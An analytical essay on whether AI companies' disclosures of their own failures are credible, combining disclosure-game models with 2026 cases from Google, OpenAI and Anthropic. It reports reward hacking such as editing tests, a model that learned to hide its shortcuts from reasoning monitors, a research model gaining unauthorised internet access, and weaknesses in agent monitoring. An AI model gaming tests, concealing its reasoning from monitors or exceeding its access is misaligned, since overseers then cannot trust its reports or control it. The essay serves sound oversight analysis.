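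*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the newer data, estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which programmers had predicted a large benefit. The highest estimate for a single programmer was 25%, but the highest of 57 estimates is likely to be partly due to luck unless the analysis corrects for it.

Surveys produce much larger estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them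 and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

In METR's newest study design, nobody has to work without AI. Participants in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) all tried to make the same training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot compares two models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

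### Why safety researchers leave failures unpublished

Both cases are known because the researchers chose to publish. People in the field give several reasons why other researchers do not publish, some better supported by evidence than others.

Lack of time is the most ordinary reason for not writing up a negative result. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years may prefer to start the next experiment rather than write up the last one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift suggests this kind of urgency, but it doesn't show that the team left any failure unwritten. The best evidence that people drop null results to get on with other work still comes from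 the social scientists whom Franco and colleagues questioned.

Safety researchers' habit of publishing informally can both reveal and hide negative results. Smith and colleagues thought their findings were a poor fit for a paper and posted them as a collection of "snippets", so without an informal outlet the results might never have appeared. The post still contains an unfinished note about adding a cross-reference. A post like this is quick to write, but it doesn't go through conference review, and someone searching the formal literature may miss it. Nobody has measured whether informal publishing reveals more negative results than it hides.

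Fear of spreading dangerous ideas is a plausible reason for withholding a negative result, but the evidence for it is mostly what people say about their motives. An account of how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat it, and a finding about training could help a competitor build a more capable model. This reason is hard to check, because a researcher who explained the danger in detail would reveal what they meant to withhold.

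There is firmer evidence that companies control what gets published. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason serves both safety and the company's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. The removed material was evidence for an assessment, not a set of failed experiments, so the case shows that companies use such powers but not that they use them to hide failures.

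METR has said of its slowdown result that an independent non-profit is free to publish without worrying about profit or intellectual property. METR has an interest in seeming independent, but publishing a result that fit poorly with its earlier work gives the claim some support. Company researchers can publish failures too, as the Google DeepMind team did in its post about a method it had invested in heavily.

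Nobody appears to have counted unpublished safety experiments, because the field has no list of studies like the one Franco and colleagues used. Each of the four reasons may explain a few missing results or many.

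## When admitting a failure is credible: models and experiments

Readers cannot see a laboratory's unpublished experiments, so they have to judge the laboratory by what its publications include and leave out. Economists have studied the same problem in markets, where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does. In their models, whether the buyer can still learn the truth depends on the assumptions, and small changes to them give very different answers.

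### How silence can reveal everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may leave a box unlabelled, but any label must be true, because buyers can count the apples later. If he promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with him before.

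Economists call this process unravelling. Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, people will expect an average of 2.9 from the rest, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing too. The expected average of the remaining students then drops to 2.45, so those above 2.45 also gain by revealing, and so on down to the bottom.

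Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product. If this result held for AI research, readers would presume the worst of any laboratory that published no result on a known danger, and laboratories would publish to avoid this. But Milgrom pointed out that the result depends on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify both the facts about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested that a more realistic model might leave the buyer unsure how many facts the salesman has, but did not develop one.

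Milgrom analysed a salesman who can report only a few of his facts because the buyer has no time for more. He reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The team with the invented optimizer likewise reported its best results when it published three runs out of forty. Readers could correct for this by assuming that the other thirty-seven had scored lower, but only if they knew that there were forty.

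### When there may be nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. According to the explanation in Smith's lecture, managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or has bad news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

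Suppose a laboratory may or may not have tested its model for some fault. If it has, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (terrible) to 100 (perfect). Readers know the probability p that there is no result. The laboratory publishes a result only if it is better than what readers would infer from silence, and readers know this. Solving the equation in Smith's lecture for this case gives the lowest result that the laboratory will publish:

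lowest published result = 100 × √p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that the laboratory has no result | Results it keeps back | Readers' estimate for a silent laboratory | Share of silent laboratories that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 9 | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | Below 24 | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 49 | 49 | 5% |

If there is a 50% chance that a laboratory ran no test, a laboratory with a result of 10 stays silent, and readers treat it as if it had scored 41. They also assign 41 to a laboratory that really ran no test, although its model would score 50 on average, because they can't tell it apart from laboratories hiding low scores. Their estimate is right on average across all silent laboratories.

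Readers of AI research are probably near the bottom of the table, because they seldom know how many runs a team made or whether a company looked for a particular fault. Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug development, where clinical trial results arrive at times that investors can't predict. The public register of trials makes it harder to hide a bad result by pretending to have none.

Laboratories may also keep results back because publishing them takes money or helps competitors. Smith credits Jovanovic and Verrecchia with a model of this, in which everyone knows that the firm has the information. If a laboratory loses the equivalent of 10 points on the scale above by publishing, it keeps back every result below 20. Publishing a result of 15, for example, would leave it with 5, whereas readers give a silent laboratory 10. Readers should still take silence as bad news in this model, but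 not as the worst possible news.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

These models assume that laboratories can hide results but can't lie about them. Many things readers want to know, such as whether a laboratory is careful, are hard to state in a way anyone could check. A laboratory can still show that it is careful by doing something that a careless one would not find worth copying.

Michael Spence proposed the best-known model of a credible signal in 1973. As Milgrom summarises it, talented workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers. The signal works because studying takes talented people less effort, so less talented people would not find the same degree worthwhile.

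Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 units to a laboratory. By publishing the complete record of its experiments, a careful laboratory loses 4 units, mostly in staff time, while a careless one loses 15 because the record exposes its mistakes. Only careful laboratories then publish, so readers can treat a published record as a sign of care. If the careless laboratory's loss fell to 8 units, it would publish too, and readers could no longer tell the two apart by whether they published. An embarrassing admission is therefore credible only if a careless laboratory would lose more by making it than the reputation is worth.

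Grossman suggested warranties for cases where a buyer can't check quality before buying but can easily see a later failure. A lawyer who can't prove his skill can agree to charge $10,000 if he wins and only $1,000 if he loses. Grossman argued that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty, since a seller with a good product would lose little by offering a full one. A laboratory could promise to pay anyone who finds a specified fault in its model, provided everyone can agree afterwards whether the fault is there.

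Cheap talk is a statement that nobody can check and that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. It can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will in effect reveal only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in its model, with a severity equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It wants customers to take precautions but also to think the flaw is 10 points milder than it is. The laboratory can't credibly announce an exact figure, because if customers believed a report of 40, a laboratory whose flaw rated 50 would report 40 too.

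The laboratory can credibly use two categories, "minor" for flaws below 70 and "serious" for the rest. Customers who hear "minor" will assume the average of that range, 35, and those who hear "serious" will assume 85. A laboratory with a flaw of 70 would like them to believe 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers "minor" if its flaw is below 70 and "serious" if its flaw is above 70. If it wanted customers to think the flaw 25 or more points milder than it was, even these two categories would stop being credible.

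According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything the sender knows when sender and receiver want the same thing, but nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. A laboratory's statements about a fault should therefore be more credible when the fault would hurt the laboratory as well as its customers.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik treats cheap talk and disclosure without lying as two ends of a range. Research reports often mix the two. Anyone can check a score if the laboratory releases the model and the test, but the team's claim that it found no other problems is close to cheap talk.

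### What an admission shows about a laboratory

Managers often disclose bad news, though they would rarely do so if firms published only what raised readers' opinion of them. Smith cites research showing that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers do this. He suggests that the models wrongly assume managers care only about the short-term share price. Managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late.

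Admitting a failure can improve a laboratory's reputation if careful laboratories do so more often than careless ones. Suppose that half of all laboratories are careful and that every laboratory has had a serious failure, which careful ones publish 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. Out of 100 laboratories, 40 careful and 10 careless ones then publish their failure, so a laboratory that does so has an 80% chance of being careful, up from 50%. For a laboratory that stays silent, the chance falls to 20%.

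Now suppose careless laboratories notice this and start publishing harmless failures, so that 80% of them also have something to admit. If readers can't tell a harmless failure from a serious one, they learn nothing from an admission.

| Situation | Careful laboratories that admit a failure | Careless laboratories that admit a failure | Chance of being careful after an admission | Chance of being careful after silence |
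|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless laboratories seldom admit failures | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Careless laboratories publish harmless failures | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Only some laboratories have had a serious failure | 24% | 18% | 57% | 48% |

The imitation hurts careful laboratories. In the first situation, the average probability that readers assign to a laboratory being careful is 68% if it is careful and 32% if it is careless. In the second, it is 50% for both.

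Readers who can partly distinguish serious failures from harmless ones recover some of the information. If they are right three times out of four, the chance that the laboratory is careful rises to 75% when it admits a failure they judge to be serious. Experts who can assess how serious a failure was therefore make it harder to fake candour.

In the last row, not every laboratory has had a serious failure. The row assumes that 30% of careful laboratories and 90% of careless ones have had one, and that they publish it at the original rates of 80% and 20%. An admission now raises the chance that a laboratory is careful only to 57%, because it also reveals that something went wrong. Readers learn almost nothing from silence, since many of the silent laboratories had no failure to report, which is Dye's problem again. Even if nobody fakes an admission, readers need to know how often failures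 occur to interpret an admission.

### True statements and hidden filters

A laboratory can mislead readers without faking anything, by choosing which true statements to make. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Zack Davis's essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) shows that interpreting such evidence correctly depends heavily on knowing how it was selected.

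A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and the side it favours comes up two-thirds of the time. Each head therefore doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

The same report of three heads supports different conclusions depending on how the reporter chose which flips to mention. If the reporter would have named those three flips whatever they showed, the odds that the coin favours heads are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of 6%.

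Readers who know which results a reporter leaves out still need to know how many flips there were. If a reporter who never mentions tails reports the same three heads, the probability that the coin favors heads is 80% if there were four flips, 50% if there were six, and 6% if there were ten. Readers of a laboratory's three published failures, or its three published successes, have the same problem when they don't know how many tests it ran.

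Running more tests gives a selective reporter more results to choose from. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips it will produce about a hundred tails, enough to fill a long, accurate report that suggests it favours tails. A company that runs thousands of tests could similarly compile a long list of small failures that makes it look frank, or a long list of successes that makes its model look safe.

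Comparing several sources exposes a single biased reporter, but Davis warns that it doesn't help if they all have the same incentives and so leave out the same things. The essay recommends telling readers how the reported results were selected, and concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". For example, a laboratory could state that it publishes only failures it has already fixed. Its reports would be just as incomplete, but readers would know not to infer that it has fixed all its failures.

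### How people respond to silence

These calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from what is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then responded to the disclosure or its absence. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

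Complete unravelling did not occur. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

A simple version of such a game shows why senders gain from this. Suppose the sender sees a whole number from one to five, can reveal it or stay silent, and earns more the higher the receiver guesses. If the receiver responds to silence by guessing three, the average of all five numbers, senders with a one or a two do better by staying silent. If only they stay silent, the right guess is 1.5. A fully sceptical receiver would guess one, and a sender with a two would then do better to reveal it.

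In Dye's model, results stay hidden even though readers are fully rational, because readers cannot tell whether there are any results to report. In the experiment, the sender did have information, and some of it stayed hidden because receivers were too trusting. Readers of AI research may face both problems at once. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of no result, a laboratory facing rational readers could hide only results below 24. If readers assumed that every silent laboratory had the average score of 50, a laboratory could hide any result below 50.

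Readers of research also get less feedback than receivers in a repeated game, who can find out what silent senders were hiding and adjust their next guess. Readers rarely learn what a paper's authors left out, so experience alone may not make them more sceptical.

### How people respond to an admitted flaw

Marketing researchers have studied what happens when an advertiser volunteers something unfavourable about its product. They call a message two-sided if it admits a weakness along with the product's strengths, and one-sided if it mentions only strengths. In a typical experiment, one group sees a one-sided advertisement and another sees a two-sided version. Participants then rate how credible the advertisement is and how likely they would be to buy the product.

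Two-sided advertisements tend to be more credible, a finding for which researchers often cite Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. But results vary between experiments, and the gain in credibility can come with a lower intention to buy. An advertiser would therefore do best to admit a flaw that few customers care about.

It also matters whether the message answers the objection it raises. Another meta-analysis found that, outside advertising, messages that raised and refuted an objection were more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that left the objection unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided ones and no more credible. In advertising, refuting the objection made no significant difference, but few studies had tested this.

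A laboratory that reports a failure and then explains how it fixed the problem is raising an objection and answering it. If the results carry over to AI research, the report should gain more trust from readers who see it as science than from those who see it as advertising. This is a guess, because most of the evidence concerns other kinds of message.

The advertising experiments test whether an admission increases trust, not whether it should. The researchers usually write both versions of the advertisement and randomly decide who sees which, so the admission isn't evidence that the advertiser is honest. People still trust the advertiser more when the advertisement admits a flaw, perhaps because honest sellers admit more flaws in everyday life. The careless laboratories in the earlier example exploit the same reaction when they publish harmless failures.

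Taken with the experiment on silence, this suggests that a company can market itself effectively without publishing anything false. It can admit a small failure, which makes it more credible, and say nothing about a large one, which many readers will not suspect.

### Four questions to ask about a disclosure

Suppose a laboratory reports that its model cheated on 3% of programming tasks in internal tests, and that further training cut this to 0.5%. The models and experiments in this section suggest four questions to ask about such a report.

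One test of an admission's credibility is how much a careless laboratory would have lost by publishing the same thing. If every competitor's model also cheats now and then, it would have lost very little. A careless laboratory would find it harder to admit a failure just to look candid if doing so forced it to withdraw a product or give up a method it had promoted. Even a very damaging admission may be weak evidence of candour if the laboratory expected the news to leak or had a legal duty to report it.

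To check the reported figures on cheating, outsiders would need the tasks, the model's answers and the rule for deciding what counts as cheating. To confirm the improvement, they would also need access to both versions of the model. All this would let them catch a false figure, but they still couldn't tell whether any figures had been left out.

Readers would learn much more from the report if it listed every kind of misbehaviour the laboratory tested for and the result of each test. Ideally, the laboratory would have published the list before running the tests. A bare table of forty test results, including three failures, would be better evidence about the model than long, candid accounts of the three failures alone.

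A laboratory that reports a failure may have picked it from many because the fix worked. It may also have designed the test, which can give it an advantage even if it publishes every result. Economists often illustrate this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case, and the same calculation applies to a company that tests its own models.

Suppose that 30% of a company's models are safe, and that customers buy a model if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. With a perfect test, 30% of the models would pass and find buyers. If the company instead designs a test that passes every safe model and three in seven of the unsafe ones, 60% of the models pass. Half of those are safe, which is just enough for customers to buy them. The company sells twice as many models as it would with a perfect test, even though customers know exactly how the test works and see every result.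 An outside evaluator could use a stricter test, but the company would keep some of its advantage if it could decide which of the evaluator's findings to publish.

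## AI companies' reports of their own failures

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures of their own in the second half of 2026. How much a disclosure reveals about a company depends on what the company lost by making it, whether outsiders can check it, what it leaves out and who chose its contents. The three cases differ most in how much outsiders could check.

### Google's accidental penalty

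Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task. For example, it might edit a test so that faulty code passes. If developers penalise such shortcuts based on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

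In one run, Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's longer safety report. During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where Google removed the "thought visibility", talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

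The 61% fall is in words, and the number of shortcuts the model admitted may have fallen much less. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. About 11 of the first 100 would have been silent, compared with 46 of the later 126, so silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The word count could have fallen further because the model mentioned each shortcut more briefly, or because it stopped discussing shortcuts that it considered but didn't take. Outsiders would need the transcripts to find out.

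Google had little to lose by admitting the failure. The run was small and was not used in any product, so Google had nothing to withdraw, and the failure supports a training policy that Google already follows. A careless company could have published the same thing. The result is still useful because other developers can apply the same penalty to their own models and see whether the models stop mentioning their shortcuts. This would test the scientific claim without access to Google's run, but it would not show how candid Google is.

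Google now publishes much more about safety than it did. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes a report that appeared weeks after the model's release and that one governance expert called "meager". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long and covers outside tests of the model's potential for misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, outside testers of a finished model would not find mistakes in unrelated training runs, so readers depend on Google to report them.

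Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released earlier, is better than any current model at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Nothing suggests that Google hid this. But the finding concerns a product, so it probably matters more to anyone who relies on written reasoning than a mistake in a small experiment does.

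Google could show more candour by searching all its recent training runs, including those behind its products, for the same mistake and publishing each result. Reporting a mistake in a product would harm the company. If the search found nothing, an outside evaluator could confirm that it had been thorough. Google does not appear to have published such a search.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the time to make its research environments more secure and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam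 Altman, had said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

A second pause began about a month later. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

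The pauses probably hurt OpenAI more than the accidental penalty hurt Google, because they delayed work on its most important models while competitors carried on. The August announcement also gave Anthropic a chance to argue, as Axios reports, that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. The second pause was more awkward because it came soon after OpenAI had announced new protections. A careless company would be reluctant to accept these setbacks just to look careful.

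That argument holds only if the pauses took place as described. A company could attribute a delay to safety when the cause was faulty hardware or a disappointing training run. Records of each job's computing use would show whether training had stopped, and internal messages from the time might show why. An outside evaluator could inspect both without publishing them, but there is no public sign that one has.

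METR's *Updates* describes a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. Someone told only that OpenAI was extending its monitoring would not have known how large this gap was. Anthropic had allowed a similar test of part of its monitoring in March, and METR found weaknesses there too.

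OpenAI could not freely choose what to reveal in August. Fortune (2026) linked the pause to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR's president later gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. Once an incident is public, a company will face questions about its response, however open it usually is. Less is known about how freely OpenAI chose to disclose the second pause.

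OpenAI's new procedures could produce better evidence. Under the rules Fortune describes, automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. OpenAI could therefore publish the number of alerts each quarter, how many were false, and how many led to a pause. Readers would think better of the company if two pauses followed from three serious alerts than if they followed from fifty. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a count.

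Even a full count would include only what the monitors caught. Fortune notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. A training mistake like Google's accidental penalty could defeat that effort, and the number of alerts would then fall as the problem got worse.

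### Anthropic's August risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document on the dangers of its models from February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed at the time. Because of the gap, it revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

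The classifier gap is a more damaging admission than Google's small run because it concerns a safeguard that was supposed to be working. A company that only wanted to look frank could have disclosed something milder. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he came to think that Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to. He thought slightly better of the company as a result, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

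Outsiders could partly test that assumption on one risk the report covered, that AI would speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which summarises the public version of the report, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

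*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that Anthropic had given METR. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public wording was accurate as a best guess but left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

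| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report (August) | Significant, but below 2 |
| Anthropic, private report (August) | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| METR, calculated from an indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, from benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

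The rows do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR's benchmark figures compare how fast models improved before and after October 2025, whatever the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with what Anthropic told the public.

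METR objected to the wording "less than two" and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI may speed up progress before further precautions apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, citing its expectations of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

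### What METR could see and publish

METR's own assessment of the speed-up was a much larger project than its review of the report. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

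Anthropic could and did redact METR's text, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These terms solve one problem with silence, because readers know that the evidence exists, that METR considered it important and what METR concluded from it, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

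Most of this uncertainty was lost when the result reached the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) presented the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while real research includes many that are poorly specified. Because the key evidence had been removed, journalists had little they could use to check the estimate.

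An evaluator that depends on a company for access also has a reason to be lenient, because the company could refuse access next time. METR's published reviews suggest that it has not been very lenient so far. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field of research.

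METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", which made the risk look smaller. This fault and the wording in August both reassured readers more than they should have. If faults were equally likely to be too reassuring or too alarming, two faults would both be too reassuring a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a slant. Evaluators may also look harder for false reassurance than for false alarm. A longer series of reviews that recorded faults in both directions would be much more informative.

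METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about sabotage by its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare what the public would see with the full text. METR said at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Its reviews are therefore much better at catching a company's mistakes or slight over-optimism than deliberate deception, such as withholding a file that METR does not know to ask for.

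In the Anthropic case, some of the evidence needed to distinguish candour from marketing exists, because METR could compare the company's private and public accounts. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic let METR see the less comfortable private account and publish its disagreement, which a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do, but it gave the public a more comfortable version. Settling whether the redactions protected trade secrets or Anthropic's image would require a second reviewer, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, to check whether the removed passages were less flattering than those that stayed in.

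### Findings that companies reportedly held back

Findings that companies did not want published at all are harder to assess. In 2025, OpenAI was alleged to have avoided publishing research on economic harm, and Google DeepMind was alleged to have tightened its vetting. Neither the allegations nor OpenAI's reply included a list of the papers that staff proposed and what happened to each.

The most useful evidence would be a list of the papers submitted for a company's internal review, with their findings and the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers approved 80% of the papers with welcome findings and 75% of those with unwelcome ones, stricter vetting would have reduced the amount of research published without biasing it much. If they approved only 20% of the papers with unwelcome findings, the allegations of suppression would be largely right. The companies must have most of these records,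 since someone has to approve each paper, but they have not published them. The records would still leave out any paper that a researcher never proposed because rejection seemed certain.

Anthropic's redactions are the best documented case of withholding among the three companies, but only because its agreement allowed METR to report them. The allegations against OpenAI and Google DeepMind rest on accounts from people who risked their careers to talk to journalists. This difference in documentation doesn't show that Anthropic withholds more. Penalizing companies for known omissions would favor those that don't give outsiders the access needed to find any.

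The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 13 companies, found them less open about risks than about capabilities. This gap would be selective reporting if the companies are hiding bad results, but not if they run fewer tests of risks than of capabilities.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

Warning that a product may be dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and admitting failure can make a company look honest. Critics have accused Anthropic in particular of profiting from both. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the company has focused on possible future catastrophes instead of the harm its current products do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, it marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it has begun to drop.

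The broadest attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself. It says it singles out Anthropic because Anthropic is the only leading developer that presents itself as an AI safety company.

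The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its three charges against Anthropic: that the company warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a main advantage, that in February it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories range from the safety researcher Nate Soares to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some run or helped to found other AI companies, so not all are disinterested.

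The first charge is true of almost any company whose product is powerful and dangerous. A company that believes its AI will soon do most of its research has to tell investors about the opportunity, and if it also believes this is dangerous, it should tell everyone. To show that the warning is mainly advertising, critics would need evidence that Anthropic exaggerates the danger or describes the same fact differently to different audiences.

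The August report is a small test of whether Anthropic uses fear to sell. If Anthropic wanted to advertise its power, it had reason to round its estimate up and announce that AI had doubled the speed of its research. It rounded down, which fits better with a company trying to avoid alarm, or the obligations in its own policy. The November filing is evidence for the opposite view, since investors might take news of accelerating progress as a reason to buy. But a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal penalties, so Anthropic was not free to write whatever suited its image.

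The February change of policy is better evidence for the critics. A promise to stop is a credible signal only while the company would have to keep it even at a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before its competitors had slowed down. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a wider weakening of safety pledges among AI companies, and quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute on how far Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have moved towards military work. Mistral, a French developer, replied that the report behind the article was unfair to companies that release their models for others to adapt.

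Disclosure is useful to Anthropic when critics attack the company. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and, as Fortune (2026) reported, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's reply that it had "always been transparent" about the risks and benefits of AI. A company can be open about a danger without reducing it, and the reply did not answer Coxon's complaint about priorities.

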